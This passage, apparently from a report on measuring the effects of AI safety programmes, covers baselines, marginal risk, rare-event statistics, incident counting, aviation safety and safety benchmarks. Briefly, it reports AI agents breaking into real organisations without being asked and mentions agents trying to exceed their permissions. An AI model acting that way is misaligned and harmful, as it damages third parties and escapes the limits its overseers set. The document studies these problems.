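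Those totals depend on the assumption that the rate would otherwise have stayed at 145, which treats a past level as the counterfactual. Under this assumption, the savings also grow without further progress. The rate was still about 121 in 2014, but AHRQ's *Interim Data From National Efforts To Make Care Safer, 2010-2014* adds another $7.8 billion for that year and puts the total at $19.8 billion. This is fair if hospitals would have stayed at 145 indefinitely, which becomes less plausible each year.

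Peter Pronovost and Ashish Jha (2014) criticised the early claims in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. (Their text appears in *CMMI blows a billion dollars on a flawed study*, a post by PNHP, which campaigns for public health insurance.) They pointed out that CMS had compared one period before the programme with one period after it, had fixed neither in advance, and had not measured any comparison hospitals over the same time. CMS had also let each network define its own measures. Pronovost told HealthLeaders Media that he had objected to this at the planning stage because it would make it impossible to establish the size of the impact. The programme cost nearly $1 billion, and he and Jha argued that for that money CMS could have randomly assigned hospitals to start earlier or later.

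Conway, Wagner and colleagues (2014) replied for CMS, in *Did Hospital Engagement Networks Actually Improve Care?*, that the programme did have an independent evaluation and that its first report was public. This was true, but the report did not support a claim about the programme's effect. In a passage that PNHP quotes, the evaluators wrote that they could not yet tell how much of the improvement was due to the Partnership's work with hospitals.

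The later *Project Evaluation Activity in Support of Partnership for Patients* (Fornango, Tignini and colleagues, 2015) compared hospitals that had joined a network with the roughly 28% that had not. It weighted the data to make the two groups similar and applied difference-in-differences. Harms generally fell in both groups, with no detectable difference in the size of the fall. The clearest example is readmissions, which began to fall faster nationally in early 2012, just as the networks started work, but did not fall measurably faster in the hospitals that had joined. Without the comparison group, the national trend would have looked like strong evidence for the programme.

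The evaluation also has weaknesses. It found no evidence that the campaign reduced the overall count of harms by 20% or more, but the whole national fall was 17%, so this rules out very little. The campaign also encouraged its networks to open their workshops to outside hospitals. If those hospitals learned from the workshops, the comparison group received part of the treatment, and the method would underestimate the effect. Fornango and colleagues noted the irony that the more hospitals the campaign reached, the harder it became to show that it had worked. Payment reforms and other safety schemes could equally have produced the whole improvement. Hospitals became safer, and 50,000 is a usable estimate of the change in deaths, but nobody has a good estimate of the Partnership's effect.

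For the next phase, the government replaced the 2010 baseline with the 2014 level of 121 harms per 1,000 discharges and set a target of 97, according to CMS's *Welcome to the Partnership for Patients*. The first baseline lasted only four years, even though a fall or an infected wound in a hospital means much the same from one year to the next.

### Why baselines age faster in AI

A baseline in AI may be out of date before the study that uses it appears. Developers replace their models every few months, and if they withdraw the old ones, nobody can measure them again with a better test. Users also get better at prompting, and the tools available to comparison groups improve. A randomised trial can remove most of the biases described so far, but its results still go out of date.

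*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each person had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and five tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no protocols or human guidance. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half, the control group, could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked chatbots and removed AI summaries from search results for this group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

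The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters and with it multiplying them by about two and a half.

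The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the control group would succeed, nearly three times the actual figure. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore also pooled the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. The evidence suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one.

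The mistaken forecast is a good reason to measure a baseline instead of assuming one. If the researchers had run the trial without a control group and compared the 5.2% with the 18.8% they expected, they would have concluded that AI made novices much worse. In the cell-growing task, 55% of the control group succeeded, against 69% of those with AI. The researchers had expected this task to be hard, so an evaluator who saw only the 69% might have made the opposite mistake and given the models most of the credit.

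The trial does not show how much later models would help. Most of the work used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of 39. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to those models and to users with four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and more practised users may get more out of them. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. A minister who cites it in late 2026 as evidence that chatbots don't help amateur biologists would be wrong about both what it found and which models it tested.

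### Marginal risk

The control group in the biology trial represents a world without AI. For many decisions that is no longer the relevant comparison, because anyone whom one model refuses can try another. The marginal risk of a model is the risk that it adds to what people can already do without it:

$$\text{marginal risk}=R_{\text{with the model}}-R_{\text{without it}}.$$

The second term includes search engines, textbooks and every other model that people can get. The idea became prominent in the debate over open-weight models, whose critics often cited dangers that already existed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. An assessor specifies the threat, establishes the existing risk and defences, and then looks for evidence of what the open model adds.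 The assessor also considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk and lists the assumptions and uncertainties. Many earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

Marginal risk is the right quantity for deciding whether to release one more model, but it can hide growth in total risk. Suppose that 5% of determined amateurs would succeed at a certain attack without AI. Ten models are then released in turn, and each raises the success rate by two percentage points over the best tool already available. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of two points, yet the success rate has risen from 5% to 25%. Tracking that increase requires a fixed baseline as well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity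 Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the risk from scenarios such as phishing and ransomware if attackers made no significant use of AI. Such a baseline will become harder to estimate from fresh data as more attackers use AI.

The baseline of existing tools moves quickly, and AISI has measured how quickly for cyber-attacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the four-to-seven-month gap mentioned earlier, pairs each open-weight model with the closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

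In February, then, Opus 4.6 without its safeguards would have given an attacker help that no open-weight model offered. By June, GLM-5.2 offered about the same help on the short tasks, for roughly $6 a task instead of $15. The marginal risk of Opus 4.6 had fallen sharply on this measure because dangerous help had become easier to get elsewhere, although Anthropic had done nothing to make the model safer. It would therefore be misleading for a company to report this kind of fall in marginal risk as progress in safety.

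A lag in months is also an imperfect measure of that baseline, since closed models do not advance at a steady pace. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a newer open-weight model from July performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. So the lag can shrink in months while the difference in ability grows. AISI's estimate covers only cyber-attacks, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

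Users can weaken an open-weight model's safeguards after release, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats a comparison on release day as insufficient. It recommends naming in advance which changes should prompt another comparison.

### When a programme can build a comparison group

The lottery that Pronovost and Jha proposed for hospitals would suit many AI safeguards. Developers often introduce a new safeguard in stages to catch bugs before it reaches everyone. If they randomised the order in which accounts received it, the accounts still waiting would form a comparison group with almost no extra work. Randomisation also keeps regression to the mean from biasing the comparison, and it gives good reason to expect that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the safeguard. The comparison lasts only until the final stage, so it can measure the effect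 over the first weeks but not after attackers have had a year to adapt.

For common misuse, the numbers required are manageable. With rates of 50 and 30 per million sessions, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(50+30)}{(50-30)^2}\approx 1.6\ \text{million sessions}$$

in each group. It would need more if a few persistent attackers accounted for many of the misuses. The developer also has to count misuse in the same way in both groups. If the safeguard itself flags misuse that would otherwise go unnoticed, the protected group will appear to get worse.

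Displacement is harder to avoid, because an attacker whose account has the new safeguard can open another account and hope to land in the unprotected group. Assigning whole organisations or countries by lot reduces this, but the result is less certain because there are fewer units to compare. If testers have found a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, the developer should, for ethical reasons, fix it for everyone at once and accept a weaker evaluation.

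Research funders could also use lotteries. Most receive more good proposals than they can fund, and those just above and just below the funding line are hard to tell apart. A funder could choose among these by lot and check several years later whether the winners had achieved more than the losers, though some of the losers may have found money elsewhere.

Other programmes have no realistic comparison group. Nobody can phase in the release of an open-weight model, because once the weights are public anyone can copy them. A law that covers every developer leaves no others in the country to compare them with, and developers in another country differ in too many other ways. If the harm is a thousand times rarer than in the example, each group needs 1.6 billion sessions, and no number is enough for a catastrophe that has never happened. AISI's testing is an intermediate case. Leaving the most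 capable models untested for the sake of an experiment would be reckless. But if AISI had time to test only half of the less capable models, it could choose that half at random and have outside testers examine both halves six months later.

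## Measuring harms that are rare or have not happened

No AI catastrophe has occurred so far, but that does not show whether safety programmes work. Waiting for a longer record helps less than one might expect, and the difference can be calculated.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an event has a fixed chance $p$ of happening in each of $n$ independent trials, and it hasn't happened yet. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that still fits the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

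$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If an AI agent finishes 3,000 tasks without deleting a file it should have kept, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If each trial is a year, a century without a catastrophe only puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 years without one.

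Even this favours AI, because the trials are not independent and $p$ is not fixed. A million sessions with one model all share that model's flaws. If an untried input would make the model do something disastrous, a million ordinary sessions provide no evidence about it. The record also restarts whenever the developer replaces the model.

A year without fatal accidents can be evidence of improvement when the earlier rate was high. *Safer Skies Position Report* (Duke, 2003) describes how officials congratulated American airlines in February 2003 on flying through 2002 without a death. In the mid-1990s the airlines had averaged 5.3 fatal accidents a year. By the rule of three, a year with none is compatible with any average up to three, so 2002 was good evidence that the rate had fallen. It did not establish that the average was close to zero, and in January 2003, a month before the congratulations,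 a crash in Charlotte had killed 21 people.

Now suppose that serious AI incidents do happen, at two a year, and a programme halves them to one. Evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The square root of a count of random events has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever the average, so the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt2$. The expected difference must be $1.96+0.84=2.8$ times as large as that. With $T$ years of data before the programme and $T$ after,

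$$\sqrt{T}\,(\sqrt2-\sqrt1)=\frac{2.8}{\sqrt2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{2.8^2}{2(\sqrt2-1)^2}\approx 23\ \text{years}.$$

The evaluators need 46 years of data in total, and nothing else can change the rate during that time. Larger effects are easier to detect, and a cut of 80% takes about six years of data on each side. More frequent events help even more. With 200 events a year at the start, evaluators could detect a halving with 12 weeks of data on each side.

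### Rates and totals

In the last section, a safeguard helped bring chatbot A's misuse down from 40 to 30 per million sessions. Let its sessions grow from 10 million to 30 million over the same year:

$$40\times 10=400\ \text{misuses},\qquad 30\times 30=900\ \text{misuses}.$$

The rate of misuse per session has fallen by a quarter, but the total amount of misuse has more than doubled. To keep the total at 400, the developer would have had to cut the rate to about 13. The rate is the better measure of how well the safeguard works, while the total better measures the harm to society. A company that publishes only the rate when usage is growing rapidly leaves out the increase in total harm.

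American aviation planners faced the same problem in the 1990s. Commercial airlines had about six fatal accidents a year, and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) estimated that growth in flying would raise the number to nine by 2007 if the accident rate stayed the same.

A rate also depends on its denominator, called the exposure. GAO describes the aviation goal as a cut in fatal accidents per million flight hours, whereas Duke describes it as a cut per 100,000 departures. Most fatal crashes happen near take-off or landing, so longer flights lower the hourly rate without making take-off or landing safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT used boardings instead. According to Fortune (2025), they put the worldwide risk of death at 1 in 13.7 million boardings for 2018–2022, compared with 1 in 350,000 for 1968–1977.

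The natural unit for measuring rates of harm from AI is changing. A session used to be a few questions and answers, but an agent can now work for hours in one, with many more chances to do damage. The rate of harm per session could therefore rise while the rate per hour falls. If a developer reports both rates, it can't later choose only the more favourable one.

### Harm and detection

Incident counts depend on how hard people look. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 100 to 60 in a year, while investigators get better and detect 60% of them instead of 20%:

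$$100\times 0.20=20\ \text{reports},\qquad 60\times 0.60=36\ \text{reports}.$$

Reports go up by 80% although incidents have gone down by 40%. A company that improves its monitoring can therefore appear worse than one that stops monitoring.

The remedy is to estimate the share of incidents detected, which can be done with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the company finds 36 incidents in the second year and an outside monitor, working separately, finds 20, of which 12 are also on the company's list. The company has found 60% of the monitor's incidents. If it finds the same share of all incidents, the total is $36/0.6=60$. The two searches must be independent. If both rely on the same news stories, the lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. Alternatively, the company can stage harmless incidents and count how many its monitors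 notice, though this only tests detection of the kinds of incident someone thought to stage.

### The cyberattack count of November 2026

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Burnham, said that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. This claim needs both kinds of correction. Taken literally, it means November's count was more than six times the monthly average from May to October. In the remarks reported by The Straits Times, Burnham gave no numbers, source or definition of "AI-assisted".

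Changes in detection are a bigger problem than chance. Even if the counts were as small as four in November and three in the previous six months, a constant rate would produce a result this lopsided only about 1% of the time. But suppose there were 50 AI-assisted attacks a month from May to October and investigators recognised 10% of them, for a total of 30. If November had 80 such attacks and investigators, now alert to the possibility, recognised 40%, they would have counted 32. The prime minister's statement would be true, but the monthly number of attacks would have risen by 60% rather than sixfold.

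To rule this out, the government would need to publish the count for each of the seven months under one definition, the organisations the count covers, and the number of attacks that investigators checked for AI involvement each month. It should also publish the total number of attacks, AI-assisted or not. If the total stayed level, attackers may have switched tools, which matters less than if AI had enabled additional attacks. A breakdown by severity would also help, because a simple count gives a stolen password the same weight as an attack that takes a department's services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted one such attack, at the Department for Work and Pensions.

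The best independent evidence is for October 2026 and covers breaches of all kinds. It comes from a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms, published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported large increases in incidents, many between 30% and 100%, compared with either October 2025 or the rest of 2026. Cisco's volume was more than double its average for the year. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase from October 2025. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. The doubling in ITPro's headline, *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI*, comes from the top of the range.

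These figures also have exposure and detection problems. Some firms counted incidents they worked on, and others counted requests for help. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Once a firm is at full capacity, its count of incidents handled stops rising even if attacks increase. Counts of requests can overstate the increase, because a victim whom one firm turns away will call another and be counted twice. Breaches probably did increase sharply in the autumn, because so many firms with different customers reported a rise. But the survey can't confirm a sixfold rise in AI-assisted attacks or establish how much of the increase was due to AI.

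### What public incident records can support

Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw mostly on news reports. They are good for learning what can go wrong. One well-documented case refutes a claim that something never happens, and a collection of cases helps testers decide what to test for. If the editors have checked the reports and removed duplicates, the total is also a rough minimum for the number of incidents.

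AI incident databases can't supply the rate of incidents, because nobody knows how many uses of AI the incidents came from. They are also a poor guide to trends, since journalists report more AI incidents when readers are interested in AI. The count also depends on whether editors treat a fraud with 1,000 victims as one incident or 1,000.

Developers' disclosures in 2026 are better evidence on individual cases, because developers have records of what their systems did. ITPro reports that OpenAI's agents found and used vulnerabilities across the web that summer, including the Australian government's, and that Anthropic and other developers admitted similar failures. These cases show that AI agents can break into real organisations without being asked to. It is much less clear how often this happens. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations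 dating back to April, so the public might not learn of a breach for months. A developer that has disclosed fewer breaches might have safer agents, or might not have searched its records.

Such disclosures could serve as a measure if the developer also reported how many agent runs it reviewed, how it chose them, and what it counts as an incident. If a developer found three breaches in a random sample of 100,000 runs, an outsider could put the true rate between about 0.6 and 8.8 per 100,000 with 95% confidence. That range is wide, but outsiders could compare a later sample with it.

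### The 80% goal in American aviation

Aviation has had longer to work on these problems. In the 30 months to January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to AeroSafety World (2007). A White House commission under Vice President Al Gore responded in February 1997 by setting a goal to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it.

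The baseline was the rate in 1994–96, when there were 16 fatal accidents. Deaths were unusually high in those years. Duke counts 800, close to half of the 1,756 that GAO counts for the decade from 1988 to 1997. Deaths would probably have fallen without any programme, through regression to the mean. The number of accidents was less unusual, so by choosing the accident rate, the commission made the goal harder to reach by luck. But in 2000, two years after the FAA launched its part of the effort, GAO found that the bodies involved had still not agreed how to measure progress.

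The results depend on the measure. By September 2007 the fatal accident rate had fallen by about 65%, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007), so CAST had missed its goal. AeroSafety World gives a modelled reduction of 73%. CAST's analysts had estimated how much of the risk in past accidents each safety project would remove, and they added up these reductions as the industry carried out the projects. Duke had reported the same 73% in 2003, as a prediction. The model used accidents up to 2000, so a crash in 2006 would have affected the 65% but not the 73%. For the decade from 1998 to 2008, NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, gives an 83% fall in fatality risk, which takes account of how many people died in each accident. It credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". CAST had no comparison group,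 so nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

Chance makes the figures even less certain. Duke wrote in 2003 that the airlines had met the ten-year goal in five. He listed ten fatal accidents in the five and a half years from October 1997, or 1.8 a year, against 5.3 in the baseline years. That is a fall of 66% before any adjustment for growth in traffic. The standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is

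$$\frac{10/5.5}{16/3}\times e^{\pm1.96\sqrt{1/10+1/16}}\approx 0.15\ \text{to}\ 0.75,$$

so the true fall could have been anywhere from 25% to 85%. Flying had almost certainly become safer, but the accident count couldn't settle whether CAST was far short of its goal or had already reached it.

### Weighting accidents by severity

All fatal accidents count equally in a fatal accident rate, however many people die. Five of the ten accidents on Duke's list killed one person each, and in three of those a propeller struck someone. Another, the crash of an Airbus in New York, killed more than 260 people.

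CAST's current measure, fatality risk, weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives an example with four accidents in 3 million flights. One killed everybody on board, two each killed half, and one killed nobody. That is equivalent to $1+0.5+0.5+0=2$ accidents that killed everybody on board, or 0.67 per million flights.

The two measures can change by quite different amounts. From 1987 to 2000, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) counted 77 accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft, and the deaths amounted to 43.9 full planeloads, according to figures on ICAO's website. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents and 13.9 planeloads. Accidents therefore fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.8 a year, while planeloads fell by four-fifths, from 3.1 to 0.6 a year. The accident rate alone would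 not show that accidents had become less deadly.

The FAA's *Portfolio of Goals FY 2008* (2008) gives a similar reason for replacing the fatal accident rate with deaths per 100 million people on board. The average accident was killing fewer people, and the new measure is easy to understand and reflects the risk to an individual. A presentation to ICAO records that CAST also replaced its 80% goal with one of halving fatality risk between 2010 and 2025.

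The price of weighting by severity is more noise, since one large accident can outweigh all the others. If $w_i$ is the number of deaths in accident $i$, the deaths carry about as much statistical information as

$$\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

accidents of equal size. For Duke's ten accidents this comes to about two.

The FAA's target illustrates the problem. The agency aimed to cut deaths per 100 million people on board from a baseline of 8.9 in 1997–2006 to 4.4 by 2025. Its *FY 2021 Portfolio of Goals* records that the rate never exceeded 0.6 between 2015 and 2020, when the yearly targets were between 5.7 and 6.9, and warns that one accident could swing the rate. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing more than 60 people. American airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so this accident alone amounts to about 6 deaths per 100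 million, well above the target. Nobody could have predicted the collision from six years of results far below the target, and one bad year is not evidence that flying has become as dangerous as it was in 2000.

AI programmes would have to weigh harms that are harder to compare than deaths, such as a stolen database against a day without hospital computers. The choice of weights can hide a problem. Turbulence killed only four people in 50 years, according to AeroSafety World, but caused the largest share of serious injuries, so it barely affects a measure based on deaths. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) also excludes hijackings and other security events. An AI programme couldn't exclude deliberate misuse, because that is a large part of what it is trying to prevent. Programmes should publish the unweighted counts next to the weighted figure, so that readers who disagree with the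 weights can apply their own.

### Near misses and leading indicators

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are an attractive measure because they are far more common than disasters. For example, an unstable approach almost always precedes a crash on landing, but many unstable approaches end in nothing worse than a hard landing. GAO suggested counting such precursors as proxies for fatal accidents. It wanted events that were measurable, had available data, and happened often enough to show progress.

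One of the American teams was trying to prevent engine parts from breaking loose and piercing the aircraft. Such failures had caused two fatal accidents in ten years, too few to learn from, so the team counted serious incidents, which happened about 1.5 times a year. It aimed to halve their rate through more thorough inspections. GAO thought that two to five years might be enough to judge the result. That was far too optimistic for the incident count alone, because the formula used earlier gives about 30 years of data before the change and 30 years after it, at constant traffic. The team's second measure was the number of cracks that inspectors found in engine disks. Nobody had records of how many disks inspectors had checked in the past, so this measure had no baseline. The number of cracks found also rises when inspections are more thorough.

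Common events give more precise figures, but they may have different causes from the rare events that people care about. The FAA sorts runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake, into four categories by risk of collision. In 2002 it dropped the two milder categories from its headline measure because they "tended to mask true safety risk", which left only 28 incursions to count in 2004. Rapid7's figures for October 2026 show the same pattern, with minor intrusions rising while severe ones stayed level.

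Near misses can serve as a leading indicator, a measure that changes before harm occurs. Such an indicator should predict harm in data that was not used to choose it before anyone relies on it. If a developer tests 40 indicators against last year's incidents at the 5% significance level, about two will appear to predict them by chance even if none has predictive value, and those two will probably fail to predict the next year's incidents.

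Suppose a developer suspects that agents' attempts to exceed their permissions predict actual breaches. It could use data from half of its business customers to choose the exact indicator, then write down a forecast of next year's breaches for each customer in the other half. After the year ends, it would compare the forecast's errors with those of a simple rule, such as predicting that each customer will have the same number of breaches as last year. If the indicator doesn't predict breaches more accurately than the simple rule, it is not worth collecting. The same test would suit measures of the models themselves, such as jailbreak hours.

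An indicator that passes the test may still predict only minor harms and not major ones. Injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery, for example, did not predict the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people. The test also needs a fair number of harmful events in the held-back data, so developers could use it to validate an indicator of ordinary breaches but not one of an AI catastrophe. Using an indicator of small failures to predict a catastrophe depends on an argument that both have the same causes.

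### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Another way to get a number for something that has never happened is to ask experts how likely it is. Their answers can be scored once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result:

$$(p-o)^2,\qquad o=1\ \text{if the event happens, and }0\text{ if not}.$$

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If there is no catastrophe, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the expert who said 1% wins, but that expert would win nine times out of ten even if the true chance were 10%. A decade without a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by a factor of only $0.99/0.90=1.1$. It would take about 31 such decades to favour it by 20 to 1, which is another form of the rule of three.

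Forecasters can build a record faster on smaller questions with early answers, such as whether testers will find a universal jailbreak in the next model they examine. People who do well on many of these deserve more trust than people who do badly or refuse to be scored. No one knows whether their skill extends to unprecedented events over several decades. Some expert judgements can't be scored. AISI believes that AI capabilities could outrun human control, and calls this "highly uncertain", but it gives no probability or date, so no result would count against the belief.

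If an expert panel's median estimate of the probability of a harm falls from 10% to 7% in the three years after a programme begins, the programme may not be the cause. The panel may have different members or a differently worded question, and its members will have seen new models and the work of every other programme. The estimate may also stay the same while the programme succeeds, because the experts expected it to succeed from the start.

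It is better to ask the same experts for two estimates of the risk, one if the programme goes ahead and one if it doesn't. If they answer 8% and 10%, they believe the programme removes two percentage points of risk. This helps in deciding what to fund, but it is a forecast of the effect, not a measurement. Only one of the two cases will happen, so the other estimate can never be checked against an outcome. CAST's 73% was also an expert estimate of a programme's effect, but people could at least compare it with the accident record.

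Research funders could score both kinds of estimate on a smaller scale. If a funder chooses between equally good proposals by lot, as the last section suggested, forecasters can predict what the winners will achieve with the money and what the losers will achieve without it. After a few years, the funder can compare the predictions with each group's results. No single grant could visibly change the risk of catastrophe, so the forecasts would cover results such as a working method for detecting deceptive models. Their accuracy would still show whether experts can tell which safety work makes a difference.

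## Proxy measures of how safe AI systems are

No one can check an indicator against catastrophes that have not happened, so most published evidence about AI safety describes the models instead. Developers count how many harmful requests a model refuses, and institutes time how long an expert needs to break its safeguards. These measures are proxies for harm, and some are much better than others.

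### Four tests of a proxy

A valid proxy covers the risk it is meant to measure. The 100 hacking requests in the first section's example cover people who ask a chatbot for help breaking into a computer, but not an agent that breaks into one unprompted.

A good proxy measure also predicts how models behave in use. If models with better scores cause as many problems after release as models with worse scores, the score is not a useful proxy for safety, however careful the testing was. Checking this requires post-release records, which usually only the developer has.

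A good proxy measure responds to safety work. Evaluators can test this by measuring the same model with a safeguard on and then off. If the score stays the same, either the safeguard does nothing or the measure can't detect its effect.

Finally, a good proxy measure captures something beyond general ability. A more capable model will score higher on almost any test, including one labelled as a safety test. Some risks do fall as models improve. For example, a model that understands its instructions will delete fewer files by mistake. But a safety programme can't take credit for a rise in scores that would have happened without it.

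### What 210 benchmarks cover

Benchmarks are the most familiar proxy. Each consists of a set of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring a model's responses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by the risks its designers had in mind, how they turned results into a measure of risk, and how they connected that measure to the world.

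The benchmarks' coverage of risks was poor. In 170 of the 210, the designers tested only for risks they already understood, using triggers they had chosen in advance. Another 33 were designed to find new variants of familiar problems. Five dealt with failures that machine-learning researchers had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, and two were designed to find behaviour that nobody had foreseen. About two-thirds of the benchmarks judged a model on single exchanges, although people hold long conversations with chatbots, and agents can work for hours. Only 72 came with a statement of the risks they left out.

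In 166 benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass rate, so a rude reply can count as much as working instructions for a poison. Designers graded the severity of harm in 36 benchmarks and gave a principled reason for their scale in 14 of those. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as approximate.

A pass rate also leaves out how often people make the requests in question. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the two:

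$$\text{unsafe answers per query}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of queries that make the request}.$$

Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for one kind of harmful help and 90% of requests for another. It looks ten times safer on the first. But if one query in 100 is of the first kind and one in 100,000 is of the second, a million queries will produce 100 unsafe answers of the first kind and a single one of the second. (That single answer could still be the worse problem, if it is severe enough.)

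Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They present this estimate as an illustration of possible exposure, not a count of teenagers harmed.

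The formula's weak point is the refusal rate. Benchmark designers often pick prompts that are hard for models, so a model that fails 10% of a benchmark may fail a far smaller percentage of ordinary requests in the same category. Multiplying by real prevalence does not correct for this difference.

The review ends with ten recommendations for benchmark designers. On coverage, they should state what a benchmark leaves out, search for unforeseen failures, and include known machine-learning problems that affect safety. On scoring, they should weight results by how common the requests are, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty, with a safety margin for what the test can't capture. To connect results to real-world harm, they should define each harm and whose values the definition reflects, record exact versions of models and prompts, draw test cases from real use, and revise the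 benchmark with the people affected by the harm. Most of this is ordinary practice in engineering. Drawing test cases from real use is harder, since outsiders rarely see what people type into a chatbot.

### Forecasting behaviour in use

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast how often the model's replies would violate OpenAI's policies, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used an automatic grader to count violations. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

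OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations and comparing the result with what it had actually done. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, which would put the harassment figure between about 7 and 10 per 100,000. That is precise enough to be useful. Few safety benchmarks have comparable evidence that they predict behaviour in use.

The check used the same model and the same conversations on both sides, so it measures errors in the simulation but not changes in what people ask once a new model appears. Only the last reply in each conversation is new, so the sample includes no users who adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. It also excludes conversations with images and conversations from users who have not let OpenAI use their data. OpenAI found two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall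 of about 40% in bad responses on mental health. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so either change could be due to chance.

OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, and there is now data from real use to compare them with. OpenAI could not make that comparison fairly because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. Its separate research found that such forecasts correlate highly with later outcomes, but a forecast for a named model that outsiders could check would be stronger evidence.

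### Safety scores that follow ability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for passing off gains in general ability as gains in safety. For many models, they combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models (the first principal component). Then they calculated the correlation across models between this score and the scores on each safety benchmark.

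Scores on several well-known benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A more capable model did better on them whether or not anyone had worked on its safety. Scores on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not rise with capability, and on tests of dangerous knowledge more capable models tended to score as less safe.

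The choice of formula alone can make the difference. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Take a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are

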